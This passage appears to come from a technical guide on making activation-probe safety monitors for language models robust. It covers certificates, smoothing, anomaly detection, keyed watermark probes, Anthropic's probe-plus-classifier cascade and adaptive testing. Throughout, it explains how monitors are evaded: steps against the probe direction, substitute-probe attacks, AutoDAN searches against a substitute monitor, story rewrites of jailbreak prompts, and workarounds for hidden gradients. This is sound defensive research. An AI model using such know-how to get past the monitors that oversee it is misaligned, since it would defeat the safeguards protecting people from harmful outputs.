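For a linear probe, the certified radius is exactly the margin, |score|/‖w‖, where the score is measured from the threshold. No larger radius can be certified, because a slightly longer step against w changes the verdict. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions and class means at ±2, 84% of harmful activations have a certified radius of at least 1, the same figure as the recall under steps of length 1 given earlier.

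Certifying a non-linear probe requires a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that a step of length e from any point changes the score by at most L·e. The certified radius is then at least |score|/L. For a probe with one hidden layer, L is at most ‖v‖ × ‖W‖, where v holds the output weights and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the first weight matrix, W, can stretch a vector. The hidden layer also sets negative entries to zero, but this never moves two points further apart, so it doesn't increase the bound.

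This product can be far too large. Suppose a probe has two hidden units that compute max(0, h₁) and max(0, −h₁), and its score is the first minus the second. The score equals h₁, so the true constant is 1. But ‖W‖ and ‖v‖ are both √2, so the bound is 2 and the builder can certify only half the real margin. The bound for a deeper probe multiplies more such factors, so it can be even looser.

The bound also depends on how a probe combines token scores. If the attacker can move every token's activation by up to e, an average or a maximum of the scores moves by at most L·e. An attention-weighted average has no such bound over the whole activation space, because a small change in the weights can move the average further as the gap between token scores grows. A builder would first have to limit the activations to a bounded region.

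The term "certified radius" is sometimes used for changes to a model's weights rather than to an attacker's input. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate such a radius for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The last layer of these models is linear, like a probe, and the radius is how far its weights would have to move before a reply's score crossed the average for its group. The same calculation for a probe with a fixed constant b gives |score|/‖h‖. In the worked example that is 2/64, so a well-chosen change of 3% in the weights would flip a typical verdict. This radius measures how much a verdict depends on the exact outcome of training, and it doesn't guarantee protection against altered activations.

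### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a certificate without any knowledge of the classifier's structure. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its standard form in 2019:

1. Make n copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry.
2. Classify each copy and return the verdict with the most votes.
3. From the vote count, calculate a lower bound on p, the share that this verdict would win with unlimited copies.
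4. If the bound exceeds one half, certify a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), using the bound as p. Otherwise, return no verdict.

A monitor can treat a missing verdict as a flag.

When an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers with the same vote share p on the original input, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), so every other classifier keeps at least that much. This lower bound reaches one half at r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

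Suppose all 1,000 copies vote the same way and the builder wants 99.9% confidence. If the true share were p, the chance of a unanimous vote would be p^1000, which is at least 0.001 only if p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, the certified radius is 2.46σ. If only 900 copies agree, the bound on p falls to about 0.87 and the radius to 1.1σ.

| Copies, all voting the same way | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
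|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Taking ten times as many votes adds less than one σ to the certified radius, so a large radius requires a lot of noise. The certificate also applies only to the voting classifier, so the builder has to deploy that classifier and run the vote on every input.

Smoothing a linear probe does not increase the radius the builder can certify. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the activation adds noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖ to the score, so for an input with score s, a share p = Φ(s/(σ‖w‖)) of the noisy copies vote correctly. The certified radius is then σ·Φ⁻¹(p) = s/‖w‖, which is the probe's margin without smoothing. With a finite number of copies, the builder has to use a conservative estimate of p, which makes the certified radius smaller. At a margin of 2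 and σ = 1, about 977 of 1,000 copies vote correctly, and the builder can certify a radius of only about 1.7.

Smoothing can also do badly on a non-linear probe. The probe in the earlier example flags every activation within 66 of a cluster's centre, and typical members lie 64 away, so their true margin is 2. A Lipschitz bound certifies this full margin, because 66 minus the distance is a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1. But noise with σ = 0.25 pushes typical copies of these members out to almost 66, where the vote is nearly tied. With 1,000 votes, smoothing certifies only about 0.5, even at the best σ of about 0.2. A probe trained on noisy activations might do better, because it would learn to tolerate the outward push. Smoothing is most useful for a trained network whose Lipschitz bound is too loose to help.

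If the builder adds noise at the layer the probe reads, the language model runs only once, so the votes take little compute when the probe is small. A probe with 100 hidden units on a 4,096-dimensional activation needs about 0.8 billion operations for 1,000 votes, around 5% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses per token. The 12.6-million-parameter probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* would need about 25 billion operations for the same number of votes, more than the language model uses per token.

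### Lowering the share needed for a flag

A monitor's builder mainly needs a certificate for harmful verdicts, and can get a larger one by flagging inputs that win less than half the votes. If the monitor flags any input whose harmful share exceeds τ, the certified radius of a flag is

σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, set τ to 0.0046% for a filter that reads text and images. This adds 3.9σ to every radius. It also means the filter flags a harmless input unless fewer than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies look unsafe.

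For a linear probe, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 3.9σ‖w‖. In the worked example with σ = 1, the typical certified radius for harmful activations would rise from 2 to 5.9, but the probe would flag 97% of harmless activations. Delattre and colleagues checked that image noise alone didn't trigger their filter, so their false positive rate may be lower. A builder should still measure the smoothed classifier's false positive rate at the same τ.

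### The loss in high dimensions

The radius of 2.46σ is an l2 distance. If the attacker may change every entry by up to ε, the total change can be as long as ε√d, so the certificate covers only ε up to 2.46σ/√d. At d = 4,096 this is 0.038σ.

Three groups showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise can't avoid this loss:

- Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that if a noise distribution certifies l∞ changes of size ε for every possible classifier, its variance in almost every entry must grow at least in proportion to d·ε².
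- Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across entries. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest l∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, so Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best.
- Greg Yang and colleagues proved that any method that uses only the vote shares under noise fails to give useful guarantees beyond an l∞ size of order 1/√d.

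These limits don't reduce the l2 radius, so they matter less for the residual stream than for pictures. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 2.4 million values in an 896 by 896 picture by one shade out of 255 gives a change with an l2 length of about 6.1. To certify a radius that large with 1,000 votes, the builder needs σ = 2.5.

Such noise hides fine detail, but many neighbouring pixels in a large picture are similar, so averaging them reduces the noise. Averaging blocks of 28 by 28 pixels would leave a 32 by 32 thumbnail with noise of only 0.09, in which a classifier could still recognise large shapes but not small writing. Certifying changes of eight shades, the usual limit in attacks on small photographs, would take σ = 20, which is enough noise to obscure even the thumbnail.

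### Certificates for supplied images

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads text and images. It paired harmful requests with a picture, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the picture only, and used Gemma 2 9B to classify each reply as harmful or harmless. When harmless replies win the vote, the certificate proves that no change to the picture within the radius will make harmful ones win, as long as the text stays fixed.

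Their approximation for the average certified radius, as a share of what unlimited copies would give, is

1 − 1.64 × z/√n

where z is 3.29 at their confidence level. It predicts that 100 copies give about 56% of the radius from 1,000 copies. They measured roughly 60%. An ordinary reply took around 1.6 seconds on four A100 GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38. A builder could smooth a probe's verdict in the same way for less, because the model would have to run only as far as the probe's layer and wouldn't have to write a reply.

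Seferis and colleagues also prove that the certificate still holds when the judge makes mistakes, provided its error rate is below one half. However, they assume that the judge mislabels harmless and harmful replies at the same rate. Suppose instead that half the replies are harmless, and the judge recognises all of these but also labels 40% of the harmful ones harmless. The measured harmless share is then 70%, and the builder would certify a radius even though the true share of 50% is too low to certify any.

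This kind of certificate suits an attacker who supplies images, since it covers any small change to the colour values. Adding the noise to vectors that enter the model directly would give the same kind of guarantee against an attacker who supplies those vectors. If the attacker writes into the layer the probe reads, the right choice is the margin, a Lipschitz bound or smoothing at that layer.

### A ball around an activation is not a set of texts

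None of these certificates covers an attacker who changes the input text. In the worked example, a typing error like those David and colleagues tested moves an activation by about 49, but the certified radius is only 2. The activations of all other texts may lie outside that radius.

Increasing the radius doesn't solve this. A ball of radius 49 around a typical harmful activation would also contain that activation shifted by 4 against w, which would have the score of a typical harmless one. A classifier that labeled that whole ball harmful would flag almost everything, because the ball extends equally far in every direction.

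Inserting or deleting a word also changes the number of vectors and moves every later token to a new position. A certificate for a fixed list of vectors doesn't cover these changes. According to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover even a single word edit.

### Certificates that count changed words

A certificate for text can instead measure an attack by the number of words changed. The classifier labels many copies of the text, each with most of its words removed at random, and the most common label becomes the output. If every word the attacker changed is removed from a copy, that copy matches one made from the original text, so its label can't change.

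Suppose a text has 100 words, and each copy keeps 10 and replaces the rest with a blank marker. If the attacker replaces six words, there is a 52% chance that a copy blanks out all six, so at most 48% of the votes can change. If 1,000 copies of the original vote unanimously, the true share of votes for that class is at least 0.993, which leaves at least 0.515 after the attack. With seven replaced words, the share could fall to 0.46, below a majority, so the certificate covers at most six.

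The classifier has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. If each copy kept half the words, a single replacement could affect half the votes, and the builder could not certify any bound.

**Variable deletion rates.** AdaptDel, by Huang and colleagues, deletes words without leaving blanks, so its certificate covers inserted and deleted words as well as replaced ones. Earlier methods deleted the same share of every text. AdaptDel keeps roughly the same number of words from every long text, because long texts can lose a larger share and remain recognisable. A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep for each range of text lengths.

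The tests used RoBERTa classifiers, with 1,000 votes for the verdict and 4,000 for the certificate. The averages below count misclassified texts as having a radius of zero.

| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel+ | Edits certified, fixed 90% deletion | Edits certified, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 96.9% | 5.0 | 12.4 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 95.1% | 4.9 | 10.7 |
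| Film reviews | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Star ratings | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The method works best when evidence for the label is spread across the text, as in spam. Detecting a harmful request may be more like predicting a star rating, which can depend on a few words.

**Clustering-guided denoising.** *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the blanks with similar words and discards copies whose meaning falls outside the largest cluster. With 1,000 copies per text and ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, it reports an average of 3.5 certified word replacements for news topics and 1.6 for sentences from film reviews, compared with 2.8 and 1.2 for plain blanks. The method is about 6.8 times faster than an earlier one that asked a language model to fill the blanks.

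The guarantee assumes, among other things, that a copy's vote is independent of whether it contains a word the attacker will change. Wang and colleagues use this assumption to multiply the share of votes that could change by a factor γ, which they set to roughly p. In the 100-word example with p = 0.7, this factor raises the certificate from two words to three. But an attacker would choose the words the classifier relies on, which breaks the assumption.

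The proof also requires the filler to depend only on the words that remain. The method appears to use synonyms of the removed words as filler, so a word the attacker substituted could still affect a copy even after its removal from that copy. Finally, the certificate applies to a version of the text that a language model has shortened to its most important words, and an edit to the original could change which words the model keeps. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates than as proven bounds.

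**Hybrid smoothing of text and images.** Delattre and colleagues' certificate covers an attacker who changes the text and the image at once. Separate certificates for each can't be combined, because each assumes that the other input stays fixed, and both changes can reduce the winning class's share of votes. The hybrid method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text, then calculates how much the attacker's changes could reduce that share together.

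They tested it on memes that LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter, classified as harmless when given the text or image alone but unsafe when given both. On 100 examples where at least one method certified something, the filter withstood an average of 3.1 tokens added to the end of the text. With one added token, it also withstood an image change of length 3.8. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with about one for a certificate that covered only text. Computing the full range of combined limits with 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified less.

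These certificates are the only ones here that assume an attacker who can change only the text, but they would remove a probe's main advantage, which is that it needs little compute. Each vote needs a new pass through the language model, because removing words changes the activations. If each copy keeps a tenth of the words, 5,000 votes take about as much compute as 500 passes over the original text. A verdict without a certificate needs 1,000 votes, equivalent to about 100 passes.

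The certified sizes are also small compared with real attacks. The automated red-teaming prompts that got past Kramár and colleagues' probe rewrote whole requests as parts of stories, which changes far more than 12 words. Counting edits also doesn't account for meaning. Delattre and colleagues attribute their small radii for replaced tokens to the prompts themselves, since changing one or two tokens often switches the filter's verdict between safe and unsafe. If such an edit actually makes a request harmless, the verdict should change, and a certificate covering the edit would guarantee a false alarm.

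## Add anomaly detection, secret keys and a second classifier

Rewording a prompt can move its activation far outside any radius a builder can certify. Some builders therefore add anomaly detection, which needs no examples of attacks. They record where the activations of harmless prompts lie and flag any that fall elsewhere.

### Measuring how unusual an activation is

The usual method fits a Gaussian to a set of harmless activations by calculating their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new activation h lies from the mean:

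D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures displacement in standard deviations. It divides the displacement along each principal direction of the data by the standard deviation in that direction, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results.

Suppose harmless activations have only two entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 along the diagonal where both entries rise together and 0.1 along the perpendicular diagonal.

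| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Harmless activations further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 12% |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.005% |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8.9 | Almost none |

In two dimensions, the share of harmless activations beyond a distance D is e^(−D²/2), so a threshold of 3.03 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The detector passes (2, 2) and flags (1, −1), although neither entry of (1, −1) is unusual by itself.

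*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this distance to image networks. It fits a Gaussian to each class at every layer, measures the distance to the nearest class mean, and combines the layers' scores using learned weights. All classes share one covariance matrix per layer. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own.

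The same problem arises with language models. The covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional activation contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and a builder with 4,096 examples or fewer cannot invert it. *TrajGuard* (2026), which fits one Gaussian to harmless activations and another to malicious ones, first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation and then regularises the covariance. This reduction discards the directions in which ordinary data hardly vary, which are where an anomaly stands out most. If the builder in the two-dimensional example kept only the main diagonal, (2, −2) would have a distance of zero.

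Mahalanobis distance has given encouraging results on language models. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which models only safe prompts, finds that the distance separates them well from toxic ones because it accounts for their covariance. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a benchmark of seven kinds of misbehaviour on which the distance was the strongest baseline overall.

### Harmful activations may not be unusual

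An anomaly detector can still miss a plainly worded harmful request. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) combined the Mahalanobis distances of all layers into one score, which flagged 27% of such requests on Llama 3, 61% on Gemma 2, 65% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 92% on a 14-billion-parameter one. A classifier trained on the same activations with labelled attacks reached an AUROC of at least 0.986 on all four models. The activations therefore contained information about these requests that the combined distance did not capture.

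In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, harmless activations lie an average of about 64 from their mean, and this distance has a standard deviation of 0.7. The harmful class is centred 4 from the harmless mean, so a typical harmful activation lies √(4,096 + 16), or about 64.1, from that mean. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Mahalanobis detector catches 1.6% of harmful activations, while the linear probe catches 95%. The detector does worse because its distance includes variation from 4,095 directions that carry no information about harm, and this variation is much larger than the shift caused by the one direction that does.

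The detector is better at detecting large displacements. In the same example, it flags about half of harmless activations after a random step of length 15, and 97% after one of length 20. But an attacker who can choose the direction needs only a step of length 4 against w. This gives harmful activations exactly the same distribution as harmless ones, so no anomaly detector that reads the same layer can tell them apart.

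### Ten detectors that failed

Researchers on image classifiers turned to detection in 2016 and 2017, after most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors from seven papers. To attack a known detector, they searched for an altered image x̃ that minimised

‖x̃ − x‖² + c × (penalty for missing the wanted label + penalty for being detected)

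The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to success relative to keeping the change small. Four of the ten detectors read a network's internal values or rely on randomness, which makes them especially relevant to activation classifiers.

| Detector's signal | Attacks that ignored the detector | Attacks aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A second network's verdict on an inner layer | Caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but flagged 28% of ordinary images | Evaded it with changes 34% longer |
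| Density of the last hidden layer's activations | Caught attacks on MNIST digits but not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it on MNIST with changes 86% longer |
| Linear classifiers on the main directions of several layers | Flagged 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Disagreement between runs with randomly disabled units | Caught 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it 98% of the time, with changes about five times longer on CIFAR-10 |

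The second network had caught 99% of attacks made with older, weaker methods, so its published results greatly overstated how well it worked. The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 for a more basic reason. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so the detector rated it as more normal.

A detection signal can also come from a quirk of the dataset. One detector looked for unusual variation in the least important directions of an image. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of those digits are nearly always zero and the attacks happened to change them. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10. A builder who finds that attacked activations look anomalous should check whether the attack can succeed without the anomaly.

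Keeping the detector's weights private did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the inner-layer detector on separate halves of the data, then attacked one copy with knowledge only of the other. The attacks worked 84% of the time. The success rate rose to 98% when the search aimed for a more confident wrong answer, which required a 28% larger change to the input.

Later detectors have also often done well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina project an image network's activation into many random subspaces and find the nearest class average in each. They flag the image if too few subspaces agree on a class. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.30 to 0.79 for two rivals, including the 2018 Mahalanobis detector. However,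 they had rebuilt the rivals to work without attack examples and with little data.

The attacks in those tests used full knowledge of the image network but did not target the detector. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so disagreement between subspaces mainly shows that an activation lies about equally far from two class averages. An attacker could restore agreement by pushing the activation further into the wrong class.

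### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is equivalent to classifying the attacked input correctly, apart from a factor of two in distance and a difference in the amount of computation.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It withstands changes of length e to an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every point within e of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects:

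1. Run the detector on the input x̃, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector rejects x̃, search within e/2 of x̃ for a point that it accepts, and use that point's label.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most e/2 to reach x̃. The search must find an accepted point, because the detector accepts x, which lies within e/2 of x̃. Any such point lies within e/2 + e/2 = e of x, and the detector gives no wrong labels there. The new classifier therefore withstands changes of length up to e/2. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code able to detect four errors can correct two.

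The search is usually impractical when the detector is a neural network, so the resulting classifier may be only theoretical. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. He acknowledges that this last point is unsettled.

The proof gives a quick test of published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% under l2 attacks of length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, but the best classifier at the time reached 30%. The claimed accuracy of the 2018 Mahalanobis detector was at least 81% under l∞ changes of 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at half that size. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had claimed results that implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, mostly because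 their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

Certified results can't be overstated in this way, and they fit the theory closely. Under the theory, a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 implies a detector with 39% at 8/255, and the best certified detector reached 37%.

For a monitor, the factor of two comes from defending the harmful class alone. A monitor that flags both harmful and unusual activations still has only two outputs, pass and flag. Suppose it flags everything within e of each harmful activation and passes the harmless ones. If the builder enlarges the region that passes by e/2 in every direction, the new monitor withstands changes of e/2 to inputs of either class. For a linear probe, the builder only has to raise the threshold by ½e·‖w‖. The ceiling from the Gaussian inequality applies to the combined monitor as it does to a single probe, so anomaly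 detection can't raise it without lowering the share of harmful activations that pass.

### Hiding the direction behind a key

An attacker who has a copy of the model can train a substitute probe, which will probably find nearly the same direction as the real probe. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) avoids this by choosing the direction at random and then training the model to use it.

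A secret key, in practice the seed of a random number generator, determines a direction w at a chosen layer. The developers then fine-tune the model on labelled replies. For each token t, let c_t be the cosine similarity between the activation and w, and let KL_t measure how much the model's predictions have drifted from those of the original. The loss adds up

KL_t − λ·r_t·c_t for harmful replies, and KL_t + λ·r_t·c_t for harmless ones

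Training therefore pulls harmful activations towards w and harmless ones towards −w while keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. For harmful replies, the weight r_t rises from 0 where the harmful content begins to 1 at the end of the reply, because harmful replies tend to become more explicit as they go on. To classify a new reply, the monitor averages c_t over the reply's tokens, again giving later tokens more weight, and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold.

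Random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's activation space are nearly perpendicular, so a step that lowers the score by 4 under one key typically changes it by less than 0.07 under another. An attacker who practises on their own monitor with the wrong key therefore learns little about the real monitor's direction.

Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method and the original model, and can send the fine-tuned model unlimited prompts. The attacker doesn't have the key and never learns whether the monitor flagged a reply. They used two versions of AutoDAN, an automated search that mutates and recombines prompts. The ordinary version looks only for prompts that produce harmful replies, while the adaptive version also tries to evade a substitute monitor. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

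| Monitor on Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary search | Search against a substitute monitor |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, reads text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Watermark with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The substitute helped the attacker greatly against the ordinary probe, but against the watermark the ordinary search worked almost twice as well. A sensible attacker would use whichever search works better, so it is fairer to compare the highest figure in each row. By that measure, the watermark misses 68%, compared with 88% to 93% for the others. The watermark still helps, but much less than it appears to from the 37% figure alone. The two text monitors may also be weaker than the table shows, because the attacker practised on a smaller Qwen3Guard model when it could have used exact copies of both, which are public.

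Prompts that evaded one key still evaded another 24% to 59% of the time. Aremu and colleagues believe some replies produce a weak watermark under any key. They also searched for prompts that evaded four keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates did, and 6 of those also evaded a fifth key.

The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores by 1.7 percentage points on school mathematics and 2.2 on programming. Unlike ordinary probes, the monitor could also identify whose secret a reply had disclosed. With a separate direction for each of 20 invented people, it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing.

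The key is safe only while the fine-tuned weights are also private. Training makes w a direction that separates harmful from harmless activations, so anyone with the weights could probably recover w by training an ordinary probe. A monitor that blocks replies also shows attackers which ones it flagged, and the experiments didn't account for this. The method is therefore better suited to reviewing flagged conversations afterwards than to stopping harmful replies as the model writes them.

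### When a second classifier helps

Suppose that two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system flags anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If they miss the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second classifier adds nothing. Between these extremes, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

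If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of those inputs, so more than half of the original misses remain. The second classifier also adds false positives. If each classifier flags 0.1% of harmless inputs and they rarely flag the same ones, together they flag almost 0.2%, and the builder has to raise both thresholds to get back to 0.1%.

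Even if two classifiers make independent errors on a fixed set of attacks, that doesn't guarantee much against an attacker who targets both. If two linear probes at the same layer have perpendicular directions and the same margin m, the shortest step that evades both has length √2·m, only 41% longer than the step that evades one. With 16 such probes, the shortest step is 4m. A second classifier that reads the text through a different model may be harder to evade at the same time as the first, because the attacker has to find words that work against two separate models.

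### How Anthropic combined a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built the best-documented system of this kind. They replaced their earlier, separate classifiers for prompts and replies with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt and so can catch replies that look harmless out of context. This took 50% more computation, so they added a first stage that needs little computation.

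The first stage of the final system is a linear probe on all layers of the guarded model. It has to score a reply while the model is still writing, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that passage harmless. The training method solves this in two steps. It first averages the scores of each token and the 15 before it:

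z̄_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16

Like the rolling window in Kramár and colleagues' probe, this keeps an isolated spike from triggering a flag. The loss then weights each position by how harmful the probe considers it:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, z̄_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_j/τ)

BCE is the usual logistic regression loss, and y is the label of the whole exchange. The parameter τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and +3.

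| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss allows low scores on its harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the single high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it three times as heavily. This suits the monitor, which stops the whole reply after one flag. In tests on recorded attacks, leaving out either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, and leaving out both was worst. After training, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number.

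The probe nearly matched a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and outperformed one about a third of that size, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave a lower attack success rate than any other combination. To explain this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the recorded attacks. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's did, even though the probe was trained on another text classifier's labels.

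This is reasonable but incomplete evidence that the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Rank correlation covers all the scores, but an attack evades both classifiers only if it scores below both thresholds. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The attacks were recorded, so nobody had searched for prompts that evade both.

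The system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 works in two stages, like the Gemini cascade, except that the probe still has a say after it passes an exchange on. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

A confident probe can therefore override a text classifier that has been fooled, and vice versa. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also have two tiers, but the first tier detects high-risk topics, such as biology, rather than attacks.

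Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The table compares the system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The computation column is scaled so that the earlier safeguard is 100.

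| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about an eighth as much computation as the two text classifiers in sequence, and about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

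The other two improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original safeguard in 2025, but the rate for their own version of that safeguard was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. People paid to break the system found one vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and it took 30 hours to find. At the two-classifier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between one and two vulnerabilities. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the payments and half of the questions partway through, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the probe contributed.

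No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants in the paid trial of the two text classifiers in sequence didn't find one either, but expert attackers outside that programme later did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result from expert attackers for the final system.

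## Test the finished classifier against an attacker who adapts

Suppose a probe catches 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks. An attacker who learns which ten it missed can use only those, so the probe offers no protection against that attacker despite its 99% recall. Most recorded attacks were also written to get past some other safeguard. An adaptive attacker starts from the finished classifier, works out why existing attacks fail on it, and changes them to get past it.

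Running more random tests can't replace testing against an attacker who adapts. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker who deliberately searches for it may find it quickly. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some failed even then, and they now discourage others from citing that work to justify the practice.

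A test described as adaptive can still miss attacks that work. Almost no developers of image defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to get past all 13 of the recent defences they examined. Developers had commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence.

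### Defences that hide their gradients

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make these attacks fail without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and an attack for each. The examples in the table apply these categories to activation classifiers.

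| What goes wrong | Example in an activation classifier | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | The classifier rounds every entry of the activation before scoring it | Round as usual when computing the score, but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient |
| The gradient is random | The classifier adds fresh noise to every input | Average the gradient over many draws of the noise |
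| The gradient vanishes or explodes | The classifier first cleans the activation in a long series of repeated steps | Search only among activations that the cleaning leaves unchanged |

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on hiding their gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. Under attack, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on their own test images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which doesn't hide its gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

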